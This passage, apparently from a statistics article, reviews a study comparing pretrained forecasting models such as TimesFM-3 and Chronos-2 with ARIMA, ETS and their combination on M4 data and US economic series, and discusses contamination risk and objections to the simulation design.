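Four entries from 2018 beat every pretrained model on OWA, the competition's own score. The combination weighted by boosted trees led with 0.831, and ES-RNN, M4's overall winner, scored 0.848. TiRex followed the four with 0.855, then Chronos-2 with 0.860 and TimesFM-3 with 0.862. The plain combination of Theta, ETS and ARIMA scored 0.868, and ARIMA alone scored 0.891. The differences near the top are small. When Ebrahim and El-Kotory ranked the methods on each series, a test found no significant difference between the leader and either TimesFM-3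 or the plain combination.

They then repeated the forecasts with only the most recent part of each history. The table shows the average MASE, with the same scaling in every column.

| Method | Last 24 | Last 48 | Last 96 | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.916 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.087 | 0.952 | 0.935 | 0.917 |
| Combination of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
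| ETS, automatic | 1.129 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.966 |
| ARIMA, automatic | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

Pretraining helped with short histories here too. With 24 observations, TimesFM-3's error was 11% below ARIMA's and 5% below the combination's, though Ebrahim and El-Kotory did not test these differences for significance. With 48, the combination matched TimesFM-3. The seasonal naive forecast did far worse than in the simulation and came last even with 24 observations. Its success in the simulation depended on strong seasonality, which many M4 series lack.

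M4 is old and public, so the pretrained models could have trained on it and gained an advantage. Google's documented training data exclude M4's monthly series, but the original Chronos trained on all but the last 18 values of each. Shortening the histories does not rule out this advantage, because a model could have trained on the full series.

### US economic series from 2025 and 2026

Ebrahim and El-Kotory forecast 101 monthly US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, using the preceding 240 months. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest average MASE, 0.540, followed by TiRex and the combination at 0.556. TimesFM-3 scored 0.607. These differences were not statistically significant, and TimesFM-3 was significantly better only than the seasonal naive forecast.

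A few series account for much of TimesFM-3's higher average MASE. Its median MASE was 0.426, close to ARIMA's 0.411. When short-term interest rates fell in 2024, for example, TimesFM-3 extrapolated the fall far beyond what happened. This error is the opposite of the one on the plateau, so a bias towards the historical mean cannot explain all of the model's failures.

Google released TimesFM-3 two months after the last outcome, so contamination is again unlikely but possible. The test also uses only one forecast origin, and all 101 series depend on the same economy.

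A longer test with many forecast origins gives similar results. In *MACROCAST*, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) forecast 123 US series from 1999 to 2024, using only the data available at each date. The table shows the median root mean squared error relative to an autoregression with one lag.

| Model | 1 month ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| MACROCAST | 0.971 | 0.995 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.977 | 0.996 |
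| Moirai 2.0, small | 0.983 | 1.003 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.991 | 1.029 |

Chronos-2 may have been trained on some of these outcomes, yet its median gain was only 2% at one month and almost nothing at a year. MACROCAST, a network with about a million weights, was trained only on simulated series, some from econometric models fitted to the data available at the time. Its gains were just as small on the typical series, but it cut the one-month-ahead error for payroll employment by 25%. A pretrained model can therefore be well worth using on a few series even when its median gain is small.

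### Objections to the simulation

The results depend on the choice of processes. Ebrahim and El-Kotory compared the simulated series with the M4 series on four features, including the strength of trend and seasonality. In the original design, 48.5% of the M4 series had close simulated counterparts, compared with 75.8% in the version with random parameters. In that version, with the period known, TimesFM-3's worst ratio rose to 1.56, still well below the best classical method's 2.12. Adding outliers or more extreme noise did not change the overall pattern.

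Even so, the simulation does little to help choose a method for a particular series. Ebrahim and El-Kotory used the ten most similar simulated series to predict how TimesFM-3 would compare with ARIMA on each M4 series, and the predictions had a correlation of only 0.06 with the actual results. They also defined the worst-case ratio after seeing the results, so the early protocol does not rule out hindsight bias in that finding.

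A second doubt is that TimesFM-3, though it had not seen these series, trained partly on synthetic data and may have learned the same kinds of process from it. Google has not documented that data in detail, but synthetic training data can include trends with seasonal cycles, sudden steps, and a continuous-time version of the one-lag autoregression. Carriero and colleagues used generators of all three for MACROCAST, some of them from the Chronos developers.

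At equal difficulty, TimesFM-3's advantage over ARIMA was 4 to 6% larger on the three processes that no classical family fits. This could be because TimesFM-3 saw similar series in pretraining, or because ARIMA has the wrong form for these processes. Familiarity with common kinds of series is also a legitimate benefit of pretraining for a forecaster. It would be misleading only if the forecaster's series were of a kind missing from the training data, and the results on M4 series cut to 24 observations suggest that the benefit carries over to real data.

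Ebrahim and El-Kotory ran the classical methods with the default settings of one software package, StatsForecast. When they repeated the seasonal tests with the standard R package, the failures in the two-cycle scenarios recurred. The repeat tests also revealed one fault in StatsForecast's ETS, which had a MASE of 2.41 on the seasonal ARIMA data with 96 observations, compared with 1.04 in R. Correcting this would lower ETS's worst ratio outside the two-cycle scenarios from 2.72 to 2.13.

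An analyst could also do better than either package's defaults on short series. Hyndsight suggests Fourier terms, which describe the seasonal pattern with sine and cosine waves. One sine-cosine pair needs two parameters instead of 11, which makes a seasonal model much easier to estimate from 24 observations. Ebrahim and El-Kotory did not test Fourier terms, which might have done well because both of their seasonal processes start from a sine-shaped yearly pattern.
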